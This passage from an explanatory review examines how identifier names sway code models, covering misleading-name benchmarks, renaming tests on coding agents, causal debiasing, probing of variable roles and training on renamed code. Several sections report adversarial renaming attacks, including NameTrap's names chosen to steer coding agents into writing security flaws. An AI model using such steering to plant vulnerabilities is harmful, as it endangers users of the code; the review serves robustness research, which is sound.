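Misleading names lowered all three models' scores more than twice as much as placeholders did. With placeholders, OpenAI's embedding lost 19 points here, compared with 45 points of MRR on CLARC's functions with custom types. One likely reason for the smaller drop is that Face/Off leaves outside names in place, and these can reveal a lot about a program. In a related test, the researchers moved the outside names away from the lines that used them. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in judging whether a description fitted a program fell from 79.3% to 75.5%, on top of the loss from placeholders.

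A lower score could mean that a model relied on the misleading names, or only that the names made its answers more random. To distinguish the two, Shen and colleagues showed language models a program with two descriptions, one of the program itself and one of the donor, and asked which was right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Original | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
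| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

Three of the four models did as well, or almost as well, with placeholders as with the original names, so the rest of the code was evidently enough to identify the right description. When the names came from the donor, the same models chose the donor's description 21% to 27% of the time. This is good evidence that the names misled them even when the code contained enough information to answer correctly.

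Code completion shows the same effect. In one example, a model had to finish a function that computes the mean absolute deviation of a list, the average distance of its numbers from their mean. GPT-3.5 completed it correctly with the original names and with placeholders. When the function was called `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5 wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference, although the line before had computed an average. Over the whole benchmark, misleading names lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 88% to 73% and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's from 86% to 57%. With placeholders, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 89%, slightly better than with the original names.

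Function names probably account for a large part of these effects. When Shen and colleagues replaced one identifier at a time and asked for a summary of the code, the summaries scored an average of 16.78 when the function's name changed, 18.49 when a parameter changed and 19.03 when a local variable changed. The function's name had the largest effect even though it usually occurred only once. An attacker who can rename only local variables would therefore probably do less damage than Face/Off's results suggest.

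However, these summary scores are a crude measure. They use ROUGE-L, which counts the words that appear in the same order in both the model's summary and a reference summary. GPT-3.5 scored 15.04 when all the tokens in the code were shuffled, almost the same as for intact code with placeholders (14.97). A model can evidently get much of the score by mentioning the right topic.

### A task in which names hardly matter

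Descriptions and summaries are about a program's purpose, which names often express, so Shen and colleagues also wanted a task that a model could solve without the names. They took 317 variables from Python projects, choosing ones whose type was clear from the surrounding code, for example because the program assigned a number to the variable. The model had to pick the type from 15 options. The misleading names came from variables of a different type.

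GPT-3.5 was right 90.5% of the time with the original names, 88.3% with placeholders and 89.0% with misleading names. With misleading names, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 90.2% to 87.4%, while GPT-4o-mini rose from 82.6% to 84.9%. None of the differences from the original names was statistically significant.

Shen and colleagues take this to mean that names have less influence when the answer is plain from nearby code, which would limit their main finding. That is plausible, but this task also involved renaming only one variable in each program, whereas the other tests replaced every eligible name, including the function's. The small effect could come from either difference.

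The language models in Face/Off are also old, all dating from 2024 or earlier. Today's best models are far more capable, so these older results can't show how strongly a current model would follow misleading names.

### Summaries and predicted outputs

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested somewhat newer models: GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models first summarised programs from two benchmarks. ClassEval contains Python classes with descriptive names, and LiveCodeBench contains solutions to competitive programming problems. GPT-4o rated the summaries on a scale converted to 0–100.

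Renaming lowered the scores for ClassEval's classes from 87.3 to 58.7 for GPT-4o and from 87.7 to 76.7 for DeepSeek V3, which lost the least. One class implements the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognised the game from the original code, but after the renaming it described line by line how the program updated a grid, which may be accurate but doesn't explain the program's purpose.

On LiveCodeBench, no model lost more than six points, and Llama 4 Maverick gained slightly. Competitive programmers tend to use names such as `a` and `n`, so renaming removes little information. The median variable name is about two characters long in LiveCodeBench and about eight in ClassEval. A model can therefore look robust in a renaming test on competition code just because the original names were uninformative.

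The second task was to predict a program's output, which doesn't depend on names. Le and colleagues replaced the names with four kinds of text: placeholders, strings that are hard to tell apart (such as rows of 1s of different lengths), terms from unrelated fields such as medicine, and misleading names such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. The table shows how often the first answer was correct, averaged over the four models.

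| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 90% |
| Placeholders | 81% | 83% |
| Hard to tell apart | 76% | 76% |
| Terms from unrelated fields | 83% | 81% |
| Misleading | 81% | 87% |

Misleading names lowered scores by only three or four points on average, much less than names that were hard to tell apart. To predict an output, a model has to track each variable's value, and nearly identical names may cause it to lose track. That would be a different kind of error from being misled by a name's meaning. The ClassEval figures are rough because the test used only 37 programs, compared with 96 from LiveCodeBench.

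Some of the loss may also come from memorisation. Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model answered with the output for the old input, which it might have seen in training. On LiveCodeBench, Llama 4 Maverick did this nine times with the original names, five times with names that were hard to tell apart, and three times with misleading names. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, but DeepSeek V3 never gave an old answer on this benchmark. Familiar names seem to help some models recall stored answers, which may have inflated their scores before renaming.

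### Wrong names that Claude kept

A model can also interpret a program correctly but still repeat its wrong names. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, found this in tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in March and April 2026. The main test program was a JavaScript simulation in which points push each other apart. Guzmán Lorenzo misnamed some of its settings, using `attraction` for the strength of the repulsion and `amplification` for damping. An obfuscation tool then scrambled the program's structure and encoded its names, and Claude had to turn the result back into readable code.

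In a few trials on readable code, Claude noticed wrong names and corrected them. When the code was obfuscated, it decoded the wrong names and used them in its output in all eight standard runs. Telling it to check each name against the mathematics did not help in any run, even when the prompt warned that someone might have planted false names. In 15 of 17 runs, however, a comment or explanation correctly described what the code did, even though the code itself used a wrong name such as `attraction`.

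Changing the task worked better than asking for checks. When Guzmán Lorenzo asked for a fresh implementation instead of a readable version of the old one, `attraction` appeared in one of five runs and `amplification` in none. A second program, which finds the shortest path between two points, gave similar results.

Keeping the names may not have been a mistake. Someone who asks for obfuscated code to be made readable may well want the names its author used, right or wrong. The correct comments suggest that Claude was being faithful to the source rather than misreading it. Even so, anyone who relied on the names could be misled. The evidence is also limited because one person designed the programs, ran the tests and judged the comments, knowing which names were wrong.

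### Coding agents on renamed projects

Coding agents can search a project, run its tests and correct their own mistakes, so a strange name should matter less to them than to a model that sees a program once. Drăgoi (2026), in *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 25 tasks from two Java projects, renaming about 900 identifiers per task. In runs where the code compiled, the average test score went from 93.56% to 93.58% for Claude Code and from 94.12% to 93.83% for Codex. Both changes are much smaller than the differences between repeated runs of the same task. But the test was mild, because a language model chose new names close in meaning to the old ones, like the similar names in Face/Off. In a harsher test with only 20 cases, *AgentXploit* (2026) renamed functions, classes and variables, removed comments and moved files,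 and an agent's success at finding security flaws fell from 71.7% to 68.3%.

Agents do worse when the new names conflict with what the agents remember, or when the names suggest something harmful. When *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) renamed much of a software library, the agent's code often failed to load, and the agent sometimes used the library's old names or made up new ones. *NameTrap* (2026) chose names to steer six coding agents towards writing particular security flaws. The agents produced the intended flaw 31.1% of the time with these names, 11.8% with random names and 6.6% with neutral ones. A fixed test with neutral names would therefore have found only about a fifth as many failures as the steering names did.

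## Why names carry so much weight inside the models

Renaming tests measure how much a model relies on names but don't explain why it does. Researchers have suggested three reasons: names are good clues in the training data, a network's attention can concentrate on one informative word, and rare names have poorly trained vectors. Only the first has strong support.

### Names as clues to the label

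Much of the research on machine learning for code relies on the naturalness hypothesis, the idea that software is repetitive and predictable like ordinary language. Programmers who solve similar problems tend to choose similar names, so a model can learn which names go with which labels.

code2vec's task makes this especially easy because the label is itself a name. A typical Java method called `getName` contains a single line, `return name;`, so half of the answer is already in the body. code2vec has to learn each such pair separately, but its training data contains plenty of examples of the common ones.

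code2vec's developers tested what the trained network used by hiding parts of its input. Its F1 score was 58.4 with the full input, 40.6 without the paths through the syntax tree, and 12.3 without the values at the leaves. Variable names account for only part of the second drop, because the leaves also hold types, numbers and the names of called methods. Compton and colleagues add that the network had trained with everything visible, so it had no chance to learn to manage without the leaves. The test therefore shows what this network used, and the paths may contain more information than it learned to extract.

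Names can also predict labels that aren't names. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, imagine a vulnerability detector whose training data contains the variable `ss` only in vulnerable functions. The detector will learn that

P(`ss` | vulnerable) > P(`ss` | safe)

and will count `ss` as a sign of danger, although renaming the variable would not remove the flaw. Statisticians call this a spurious correlation. The frequency baseline in the DAMP tests is direct evidence that code2vec learned such associations, since it fooled the model using only counts of names and labels.

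### Predictions that depend on two statements

In shortcut learning, a model relies on an easy clue in its training data and may never learn the harder thing the clue stands for. Wang and Wang (2023), in *Demystifying What Code Summarization Models Learned*, looked for shortcuts in code2vec and code2seq. They deleted as many statements as they could from a method without changing the name the model predicted. In almost every case, at most two statements remained, and the remaining code averaged about 16 tokens.

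Two of Wang and Wang's examples are methods called `saveBitmapToFile`. The most important line in both compresses the image and writes it to a file, but code2seq still predicted the right name after they deleted that line. The remaining statements closed a file or reported that the method had succeeded or failed. The method's header also remained, and changing the type `Bitmap` to `Image` there was enough to change the prediction.

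The models' shortcuts include small syntactic patterns as well as names. For one method, code2seq's prediction changed when the program stored the text "save to file succeeded" in a variable instead of placing it inside a method call. Swapping the two sides of a multiplication in a factorial method made code2vec's prediction wrong, even though every name stayed the same.

Wang and Wang conclude that the models use local features instead of what the whole method does. The deletions show that a few statements are enough for a prediction, but the model may still have used the rest of the original method, because a different pair of statements might also have been enough.

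### Separating useful names from misleading ones

Discarding identifier names can make a model less accurate, even though names sometimes mislead it. Gao and colleagues report that replacing all identifiers with placeholders lowered the F1 score for predicting function names by 13% on Java and 30% on Python. They designed a method called CREAM to keep the useful effect of names and reduce the misleading one.

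CREAM starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. It has four variables: T is the identifiers, F is the rest of the code, K is the knowledge that comes from combining the two, and R is the model's prediction. The arrows form three routes to the prediction:

- F → R: the code without its names affects the prediction directly.
- T and F → K → R: names affect the prediction in combination with the code around them.
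- T → R: names affect the prediction by themselves.

Gao and colleagues treat the last route as the misleading one. In their example, a model correctly names a function `sort`, but predicts `open` after they rename the variable `arr` to `f`. They suggest that `f` often stands for a file in functions called `open`. The loops and swaps are still evidence for `sort`, but the direct link from `f` to `open` outweighs them.

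To estimate the effect of each route, CREAM runs the same network on three versions of the program: the code without identifiers, the complete code, and the identifiers alone. This gives three sets of label scores, Z_f, Z_k and Z_t. During most of the training, CREAM averages them:

Z = (Z_f + Z_k + Z_t) / 3

The training loss covers this average as well as Z_f and Z_t separately, so the network also has to predict the label from names alone and from code without names.

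When it makes a prediction, CREAM asks a counterfactual question: what would the model predict if it had only the names? It replaces the other two inputs with empty ones, which by definition give every label the same score u. The result is (u + u + Z_t)/3. CREAM subtracts a fraction α of this from the average. The terms with u are equal for all labels and can't change which one wins, so they drop out, and multiplying by 3 leaves

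Z′ = Z_f + Z_k + (1 − α) · Z_t

Suppose `sort` scores 2 without names, 1 with the complete code, and 0 from names alone, while `open` scores 0, 2, and 2. With α = 0, `open` wins 4 to 3. With α = 0.6, the total for `open` falls to 2.8, and `sort` wins with 3. Gao and colleagues chose values of α between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the dataset.

The tests of CREAM replaced identifiers with others picked at random from the same dataset. The table shows F1 scores for function naming, averaged over six programming languages, and accuracy for the other tasks. CodeNN is an LSTM, NCS is a transformer, and TBCNN is a convolutional network that processes the syntax tree.

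| Task | Model | Original names | Misleading names | Misleading names, with CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function naming | CodeNN | 25.66 | 12.19 | 15.73 |
| Function naming | NCS | 28.45 | 12.25 | 16.89 |
| Function naming | CodeBERT | 40.81 | 17.91 | 26.08 |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 63.47 | 57.24 | 62.01 |
| Problem solved | TBCNN | 96.76 | 68.45 | 83.08 |
| Problem solved | ASTNN | 98.04 | 89.43 | 96.06 |
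| Problem solved | CodeBERT | 97.96 | 95.76 | 97.56 |

Misleading names cut the function-naming models' scores by more than half, as one would expect when the label is itself a name. In vulnerability detection, they lowered CodeBERT's score by only 6 points, but that was nearly half of its original 13-point lead over guessing.

CREAM helped in every row and hardly changed the scores on programs with their original names. It also lowered ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT from 54% to 25% in vulnerability detection and from 46% to 21% in predicting which problem a program solves.

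These gains are weaker evidence for the causal graph than they seem. Because α is at most 1, names alone never count against a label. An ordinary model uses only Z_k, so CREAM's main change is to add a second prediction, based on code without names. When Gao and colleagues set α to 0, which removes the subtraction, CodeBERT kept 63% to 85% of its improvement on misleading names, depending on the task. They acknowledge that CREAM resembles an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, and that a simpler ensemble might work too, but they didn't test one.

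The graph also simplifies the role of names. A name can mislead in combination with the code around it, although CREAM counts that combination as useful. A name can also be a good clue on its own.

### Whether attention is to blame

Compton and colleagues attribute code2vec's weakness partly to the strength of its attention mechanism. The exponentials in the attention formula can certainly give one path-context most of the weight. If a method has 100 path-contexts, and 99 have a score of 0 while one has a score of 6, that one receives

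e⁶ / (e⁶ + 99) = 403 / 502 = 80%

of the total, instead of the 1% it would get in an equal split. If a variable name is at one end of that path-context, renaming the variable can change most of the code vector.

However, a model can depend on names without using attention. TBCNN has no attention layers, and it lost 28 points when Gao and colleagues changed the names. CodeBERT, which consists largely of attention layers, lost only 2 points on the same task, but it had also been pretrained on a large collection of code, so the comparison doesn't show that attention protects a model.

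Attention may make code2vec easier to fool, but this is still a hypothesis. A more direct test would be to rename variables in two versions of the model, one with attention and one without. Its developers trained a version that gives every path-context equal weight, and it had an F1 score of 49.4, compared with 58.4 for the standard version. But they compared only the two versions' accuracy on ordinary code, not on code with renamed variables.

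### Rare names and what their vectors contain

Training adjusts a name's vector only when the name occurs in the training data, so a rare name's vector may stay close to its random starting point and push the prediction in an arbitrary direction. This could explain why renaming a variable to `ttypes` made the model predict `contains` for a sorting method.

Rare names don't seem to be the main problem. In the DAMP tests, code2vec models with vocabularies limited to between 10,000 and 100,000 common names were about as vulnerable as the original model. Attackers evidently don't need odd names, although poor training may still explain why particular ones work.

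The rarest names in code2vec's table may also be less rare than they seem. In *Assessing the Generalizability of code2vec Token Embeddings*, Kang, Bissyandé and Lo built a second table of similar size for comparison. They used a similar collection of Java code and GloVe, an algorithm that gives words similar vectors if they occur near the same other words. To get about 1.3 million entries, they had to leave out every token that occurred fewer than 70 times. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the two methods may split code into tokens differently.

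A 2019 study's main experiment tested whether code2vec's name vectors are useful for anything besides predicting method names, by using them in models for three other tasks. In the clearest test, an LSTM had to identify which of 250 programmers had written a Java program. It was right 69% of the time when its vectors started as random numbers, 50% with GloVe's vectors, and only 39% with code2vec's. For writing comments, code2vec's vectors beat random ones in two of four settings, but random ones produced the best overall result.

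The third task was clone detection. Kang and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each code fragment and compared the averages. With code2vec's vectors, this method found 99% of the clones that differed only in layout and comments, but only 81% of those that differed only in identifiers or constant values. An existing tool that counts shared tokens found 93% of the latter. On a second dataset, only 3% of the pairs that the code2vec version reported were real clones.

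Missing names can't explain the poor results on clones, because the table had a vector for more than 98% of the tokens. Kang and colleagues say they found no conclusive reason. One possibility is that the vectors mostly record which method names a variable name goes with, since that was all code2vec had to learn. That would fit the other evidence that names serve as clues to labels, but the experiment didn't test it. Compton and colleagues point out that the experiment also left out the attention mechanism, so it provides little evidence about code2vec's embeddings of whole methods.

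### What language models record about a variable's job

Relying on names might mean that a model never works out what the variables do. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, tested this in October 2026 on five language models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used a list of eleven variable roles from research on how people understand programs. A "stepper" moves through a predictable series of values, a "gatherer" adds up contributions, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far, like `best` in this Python code:

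```
best = values[0]
for v in values:
    if v > best:
        best = v
```

The role depends on how the value changes, so `best` would have the same role if its name were `x`.

To find out whether a model records the role, the researchers trained linear probes. A linear probe takes the vector h that the model computes at some point in the text and turns it into a score:

score = w · h + b

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, while the language model stays fixed. If the score is high for variables with a certain role and low for others, the model's vector must contain information about the role, or about something that usually accompanies it.

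To limit the second possibility, Vasson and colleagues paired each variable that had a role with one that lacked it, in the same programming language and with similar surroundings. They used a program to assign the roles by fixed rules, and tested the probes on 4,238 pairs at four layers of each model. The average AUC was 0.906 to 0.913, where guessing would give 0.5.

They then gave neutral names to both variables in 100 pairs per role. The probes' AUC fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to between 0.878 and 0.887 on these pairs. The AUC of a simple classifier that used only the variable's name fell from 0.602 to 0.492, which is no better than guessing. The probes must therefore have used information about roles from outside the variable's own name.

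This was a mild test because all other names and comments in the program stayed the same, and the new names were neutral, so they didn't suggest a wrong role. Even so, the probes' yes-or-no decisions changed for 10.8% of the variables that had the role and 12.4% of those that didn't.

In a harder test, Vasson and colleagues kept the names and changed the code. They made 1,698 edits that removed a variable's role, using a language model to check them. Deleting the `if` in the example above, for instance, would make `best` just hold the latest value. The probes scored the original above the edited version 81% to 88% of the time, so the edits did affect their scores. But they still classified 68% to 71% of the edited versions as having the role.

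Both results can hold because an edit can lower the score without pushing it below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5 and an edit lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, the probe ranks the two versions correctly but accepts both. The old name may help keep the score high, but so may the rest of the unchanged code. The study didn't rename variables in the edited programs, so its results don't separate the two effects.

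The results also depended heavily on where the researchers read the vector. These models process text from left to right, so when they reach `best` at the start of an assignment, they haven't yet read the new value. Probes at that point were little better than guessing at telling originals from edits (50% to 59% correct at one layer). The main tests therefore added another mention of the variable after the statement, and probes there were 86% to 92% correct at the same layer. A variable's name is available as soon as the model reads it, while its role becomes clear only later. This might give names an advantage, although nobody has tested that.

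The role labels also contain errors. A person checked 660 variables, and the labelling program had found only 68% of the roles that person assigned. The errors were worst for variables that hold the most recent value.

### Having information and using it

A successful probe shows that a model contains some information, but not that the model's answer depends on it. Suppose a classifier's internal vector contains two numbers, s for the structure of the code and n for its names, and the classifier answers "sort" when s + 3n is positive. For a sorting method with good names, s = 1 and n = 1, so the total is 4. Misleading names change n to −1, so the total becomes −2 and the answer is wrong. A probe for s would still find the correct value of 1.

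Vasson and colleagues looked for a causal link by changing the models' internal vectors while the models wrote short Python programs. When they removed features associated with a role, the role disappeared from the program in 244 of 387 cases, but only 21 of those programs passed their tests. Removing random features produced working programs without the role about as often, so the role features they found gave no reliable control over what the models wrote, though a better intervention might.

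The tests by Shen and colleagues are stronger evidence that names can override what a model gets from the rest of the code. Three of their four language models could match a program to its description without meaningful names, but misleading names sometimes led the same models to make the wrong match. Shen and colleagues examined only the models' answers, though, and the variable-roles study did not use misleading names. Probing a model on a program whose misleading names changed its answer would show whether the correct information was still present inside the model.

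## Training on renamed code: accuracy and overfitting

A model can learn to rely on variable names only if its training data contains informative ones. Training on renamed code therefore shows whether a model can manage without them, and what it loses. Researchers do this in three ways:

- They replace the names throughout the training data, so the model never sees the originals.
- They keep the original programs and add renamed copies with the same labels. This is data augmentation in the usual sense.
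- They pre-train a model to match a program with its renamed version, or to recover hidden names, and then train it on the task they care about.

Papers often call all three methods augmentation, but their effects can differ. A model trained only on renamed code has to rely on other features, while one trained on both the original and renamed code can still use names when they help.

### code2vec without variable names

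Compton and colleagues trained code2vec on Java methods from which they had removed the original variable names. They compared two kinds of replacement. Type obfuscation gives each variable a label made of its scope, its type and a number. Random obfuscation gives it a string of random letters. Here is one line of code with its original names, after type obfuscation, and after random obfuscation:

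```
return input + Integer.toString(count);
return param_string_1 + Integer.toString(local_int_1);
return FDGHSXJF + Integer.toString(UJGRJWMU);
```

code2vec reads nearly all the random strings as UNK, so it can't even tell whether two leaves hold the same variable. However, it still has the types, the numbers, the names of called methods and the paths through the syntax tree.

The renaming tool failed on some files, leaving about 13.7 million of the original 15.3 million methods. To check whether the smaller dataset affected accuracy, Compton and colleagues trained a "reduced" model on 13.7 million methods with their original names. Its F1 score for predicting method names, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.431, compared with 0.433 for the full model. The type-obfuscated model scored 0.389 and the randomly obfuscated one 0.386. Some loss was inevitable, since methods such as `getName` share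 a word with the variable they return, and renaming the variable removes that clue.

### Seven other tasks

Compton and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the embeddings had become more useful for other purposes. They combined the vectors of the methods in each Java file by taking, for example, the mean or minimum of each entry. They then trained a linear support vector machine, which separates categories with flat boundaries, to classify the files. For duplicate detection, they gave it the difference between the vectors of the two files or functions.

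They measured success with kappa, which corrects accuracy for lucky guesses:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the classifier's accuracy and pₑ is the accuracy that chance alone would give. An accuracy of 80% gives a kappa of 0.60 with two equally common categories, but 0.78 with ten, because a guess is less likely to be right. The table shows kappa for the reduced model and the two obfuscated ones. It gives the number of items before Compton and colleagues capped each category at 2,000.

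| Task | Categories | Items | Original names | Type obfuscation | Random obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV or Spring | 2 | 305 | 0.952 | 0.959 | 0.991 |
| Algorithm classification | 7 | 182 | 0.699 | 0.751 | 0.758 |
| Duplicate files | 2 | 1,669 | 0.938 | 0.936 | 0.926 |
| Duplicate functions | 2 | 1,277 | 0.645 | 0.634 | 0.657 |
| Bug detection | 2 | 31,135 | 0.265 | 0.272 | 0.285 |
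| Type of malware | 3 | 20,927 | 0.448 | 0.424 | 0.449 |
| Authorship | 13 | 1,062 | 0.261 | 0.223 | 0.200 |

Random obfuscation helped most with algorithm classification, which divides teaching examples into groups such as sorting and searching. It also helped distinguish files that use OpenCV, an image-processing library, from those that use Spring, a web application framework. It made almost no difference for malware, perhaps because malware authors often scramble names themselves. The decompiler that produced the Java code had also failed to recover some names.

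The largest loss was in authorship attribution, where the classifier had to identify which of 13 people wrote a given solution to a programming exercise.

Type obfuscation was never significantly better than random obfuscation, and it was significantly worse on three tasks. This is surprising because labels such as `local_int_1` preserve information that random strings destroy. One possible reason is that the network overfit to the numbers in the labels, which are arbitrary. Compton and colleagues conclude that it is best to remove the influence of variable names completely.

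### Why accuracy can fall on one task and rise on others

Training a network to predict method names encourages it to store information about variable names in its embeddings. As a result, two methods that do the same thing can get quite different vectors, as the two factorial methods did.

Most of that difference is noise to a classifier that has to recognise algorithms, and with only 182 files, it has few examples from which to learn what to ignore. If code2vec has never learned from variable names, it gives differently named versions of the same algorithm more similar vectors, so the classifier can learn more from each example. In authorship attribution, by contrast, the classifier needs the discarded information. It may also need it to detect duplicate files, since people who copy a file often leave its names unchanged.

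This explanation fits most of the results, but Compton and colleagues didn't test it directly. They could have checked whether the benefit of obfuscation shrinks as the classifier gets more labelled files.

### How far to trust the improvements

The two largest gains come from the two smallest datasets. If the categories are about equal in size, the gain on OpenCV and Spring is six more correct files out of 305, and the gain in algorithm classification is nine more out of 182. The loss in authorship attribution is about 60 files out of 1,062, so there is more evidence for it than for either gain.

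Compton and colleagues report very small p-values, such as 9.87 × 10⁻¹¹ for OpenCV and Spring. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the files into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set. They did this ten times with different divisions and applied a t-test to the results. But a t-test assumes independent results, and any two training sets in the same round share eight ninths of their files. The test therefore understates the variance, and running more rounds can lower the p-value without adding any files.

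The p-values also don't account for random variation between training runs. Compton and colleagues trained one network of each kind, and training again on the same data might have produced somewhat better or worse embeddings.

The paper tests 23 ways of merging the vectors and reports the best one for each task. This makes all the kappas look somewhat too high, but it doesn't obviously favour obfuscation, because the chosen method is the one with the best average over all the models. In algorithm classification, random obfuscation was ahead by 0.055 to 0.077 with each of the five best methods. More worryingly, the paper gives two averages for the reduced model on this task, 0.555 and 0.672, for what appears to be the same set-up. The difference is about twice the reported gain.

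The study gives fairly good evidence that code2vec's embeddings do not need variable names for tasks that depend on what code does, but weaker evidence that removing the names improves the embeddings.

### The overfitting gap

In the same experiment, Compton and colleagues tested the models on method names twice, once with the original variable names and once with random ones. The difference between the two scores, called the overfitting gap, measures how much the models rely on names.

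| Model | Original names | Random names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.433 | 0.343 | 0.090 |
| Reduced | 0.431 | 0.343 | 0.088 |
| Random obfuscation | 0.384 | 0.386 | −0.002 |

The standard model scored about a fifth lower without the names, while the model trained on obfuscated code scored about the same on both tests.

Only about half of the reduced model's loss of 0.088 comes from how it was trained. The obfuscated model could learn from the rest of the code during training, and it scored 0.386. About 0.045 of the loss therefore comes from the lack of names, at least for this network. The other 0.043 is the difference between a model that has learned to work without names and one that hasn't.

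"Overfitting" is also a slightly misleading word for the standard model's reliance on names. A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere, but the standard model's knowledge of names was useful on projects it had never seen. A better test of overfitting is whether names help or hurt when the data changes. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) tests this on functions from the video software FFmpeg and the virtual-machine software QEMU. When the training and test functions came from a random split, renaming identifiers in the test functions made the detectors worse at ranking vulnerable functions first. When the detectors trained on FFmpeg and ranked functions from QEMU, renaming made them slightly better, so names from one project evidently misled them a little in the other. However, the results of a detector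 that used only code metrics also changed in both tests, so the renaming must have affected more than the name clues.

Renaming can also have two opposite effects that a single score doesn't show. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), language models had to recognise algorithms in code. Random identifiers lowered recall (the share of real examples the models found) by 4 to 5 percentage points but raised precision (the share of their answers that were right). One possible reason is that the models no longer saw misleading names, such as `sort` for a method that did something else.

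### Fine-tuning code search models on renamed code

Wang and colleagues tested whether further training on renamed code is enough for models that have already learned from code with ordinary names. They used CLARC, on which fixed renaming had lowered the scores of every code search model tested. They fine-tuned two of these models on 5,472 pairs of descriptions and functions, taken from different projects than the test functions. The training moved each description's vector closer to that of the matching function and away from those of other functions. They trained separate versions of each model for original names, placeholders and random names.

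The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, out of 100, for functions that use custom types.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Test: original | Test: placeholders | Test: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | Nothing | 46.67 | 15.67 | 11.27 |
| CodeT5+ | Original names | 67.00 | 31.93 | 23.80 |
| CodeT5+ | Placeholders | 60.62 | 38.66 | 24.08 |
| CodeT5+ | Random names | 59.98 | 33.82 | 32.03 |
| OASIS | Nothing | 88.30 | 68.91 | 60.19 |
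| OASIS | Original names | 78.26 | 54.85 | 45.59 |
| OASIS | Placeholders | 75.99 | 53.25 | 45.82 |
| OASIS | Random names | 68.18 | 46.43 | 45.38 |

The gap between original and renamed code persisted whatever Wang and colleagues trained on, as they emphasise, but for CodeT5+ its size depended on the names in the training data. The gap between original and random names was 43 points after training on original names and 28 after training on random ones. Even ideal training would leave some gap, because renaming removes information.

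OASIS got worse in every test in the table, even when it was fine-tuned and tested on original names, so the fine-tuning itself must have caused much of the decline. OASIS was already well adapted to C and C++, and training on a few thousand pairs may have overwritten some of what it had learned. It did better on functions that use only the standard library, where fine-tuning on placeholders slightly raised its score with original names, from 86.54 to 87.48.

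A smaller overfitting gap is an improvement only if the score on renamed code goes up. In the OASIS results, training on random names reduced the gap from 28 to 23 points, but only because both scores fell and the score with original names fell further.

### Training on one change and testing on another

A model trained on renamed programs may have learned to ignore surface details in general, or only to ignore names. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested for this difference in six transformers, including CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. They used changes that shouldn't affect whether a function is vulnerable, such as renaming the function, renaming or reordering its parameters, or adding comments. They trained a separate model on each kind of change, then tested it on the same change and on all the others. They call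 this augmentation, although the altered programs replace the originals.

On the Devign collection of C functions, the models averaged 65.7% accuracy with ordinary training and test data. The changes had the following average effects:

- Altering only the test functions lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.
- Making the same change to the training functions reduced the loss to 0.7 points.
- Making a different change to the training functions increased the loss to 3.2 points.

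The pattern was the same on a second dataset, VulDeePecker, where F1 fell by 4.3, 0.8 and 5.9 points. Risse and Böhme conclude that the models overfit to whichever change they saw in training.

The models recovered some of the lost accuracy when each training function had one randomly chosen change, excluding the change used in the test. Some of the changes resemble each other, such as two that add comments, so the models may have improved because they had trained on something similar to the test change.

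The experiment provides little evidence about variable renaming. Renaming parameters or the function lowered accuracy by about one point or less, while adding an extra function lowered it by up to 18 points, so the averages mostly reflect other changes. The small effect of renaming is consistent with ALERT's success against CodeBERT on Devign, because ALERT searched for harmful names and could also rename local variables.

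Besides being misled by names, the models often failed to distinguish vulnerable functions from their repaired versions. When Risse and Böhme tested them on pairs of the two, models given ordinary training were right 43% of the time on average, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Training on such pairs raised the average to 60%.

Faulty labels can also encourage overfitting. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labeled vulnerable in the Devign dataset and could confirm only 68. *Evaluating LLaMA 3.2 for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports pairs of functions in another dataset, DiverseVul, that differed only in name but had opposite labels. A model can fit both labels only by using the name. Replacing function and variable names throughout the data, as that study did before fine-tuning, removes this clue and makes the contradictions easier to find.

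### Adding renamed copies to the training data

Training on both the original code and renamed copies should in principle lower accuracy less than training on renamed copies alone, since the model can still learn from real names. Compton and colleagues suggested this for code2vec, along with hiding only half of the variables, but didn't try either.

Jain, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Code Representation Learning*, found that augmentation can still do harm. They trained a transformer from scratch to predict the names of about 81,000 JavaScript functions. Adding altered versions of the programs to the training data lowered the model's F1 score on ordinary code from 16.86 to 15.65. The alterations included renaming variables, adding unused code and deleting lines, so renaming may have caused only part of the loss. Jain and colleagues suggest that the altered programs were too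 unlike the test programs. One would also expect renaming to do the most harm in function naming.

Later work has not settled whether augmentation is worthwhile. *Learning Generalizable Multimodal Representations for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that, in earlier studies, rewriting code in this way often brought limited and inconsistent gains. *VulnScout-C* (2026), a vulnerability detector for C, still uses random renaming during training, but with a probability of only 0.2, so most examples keep their original names.

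### Learning to recover hidden names

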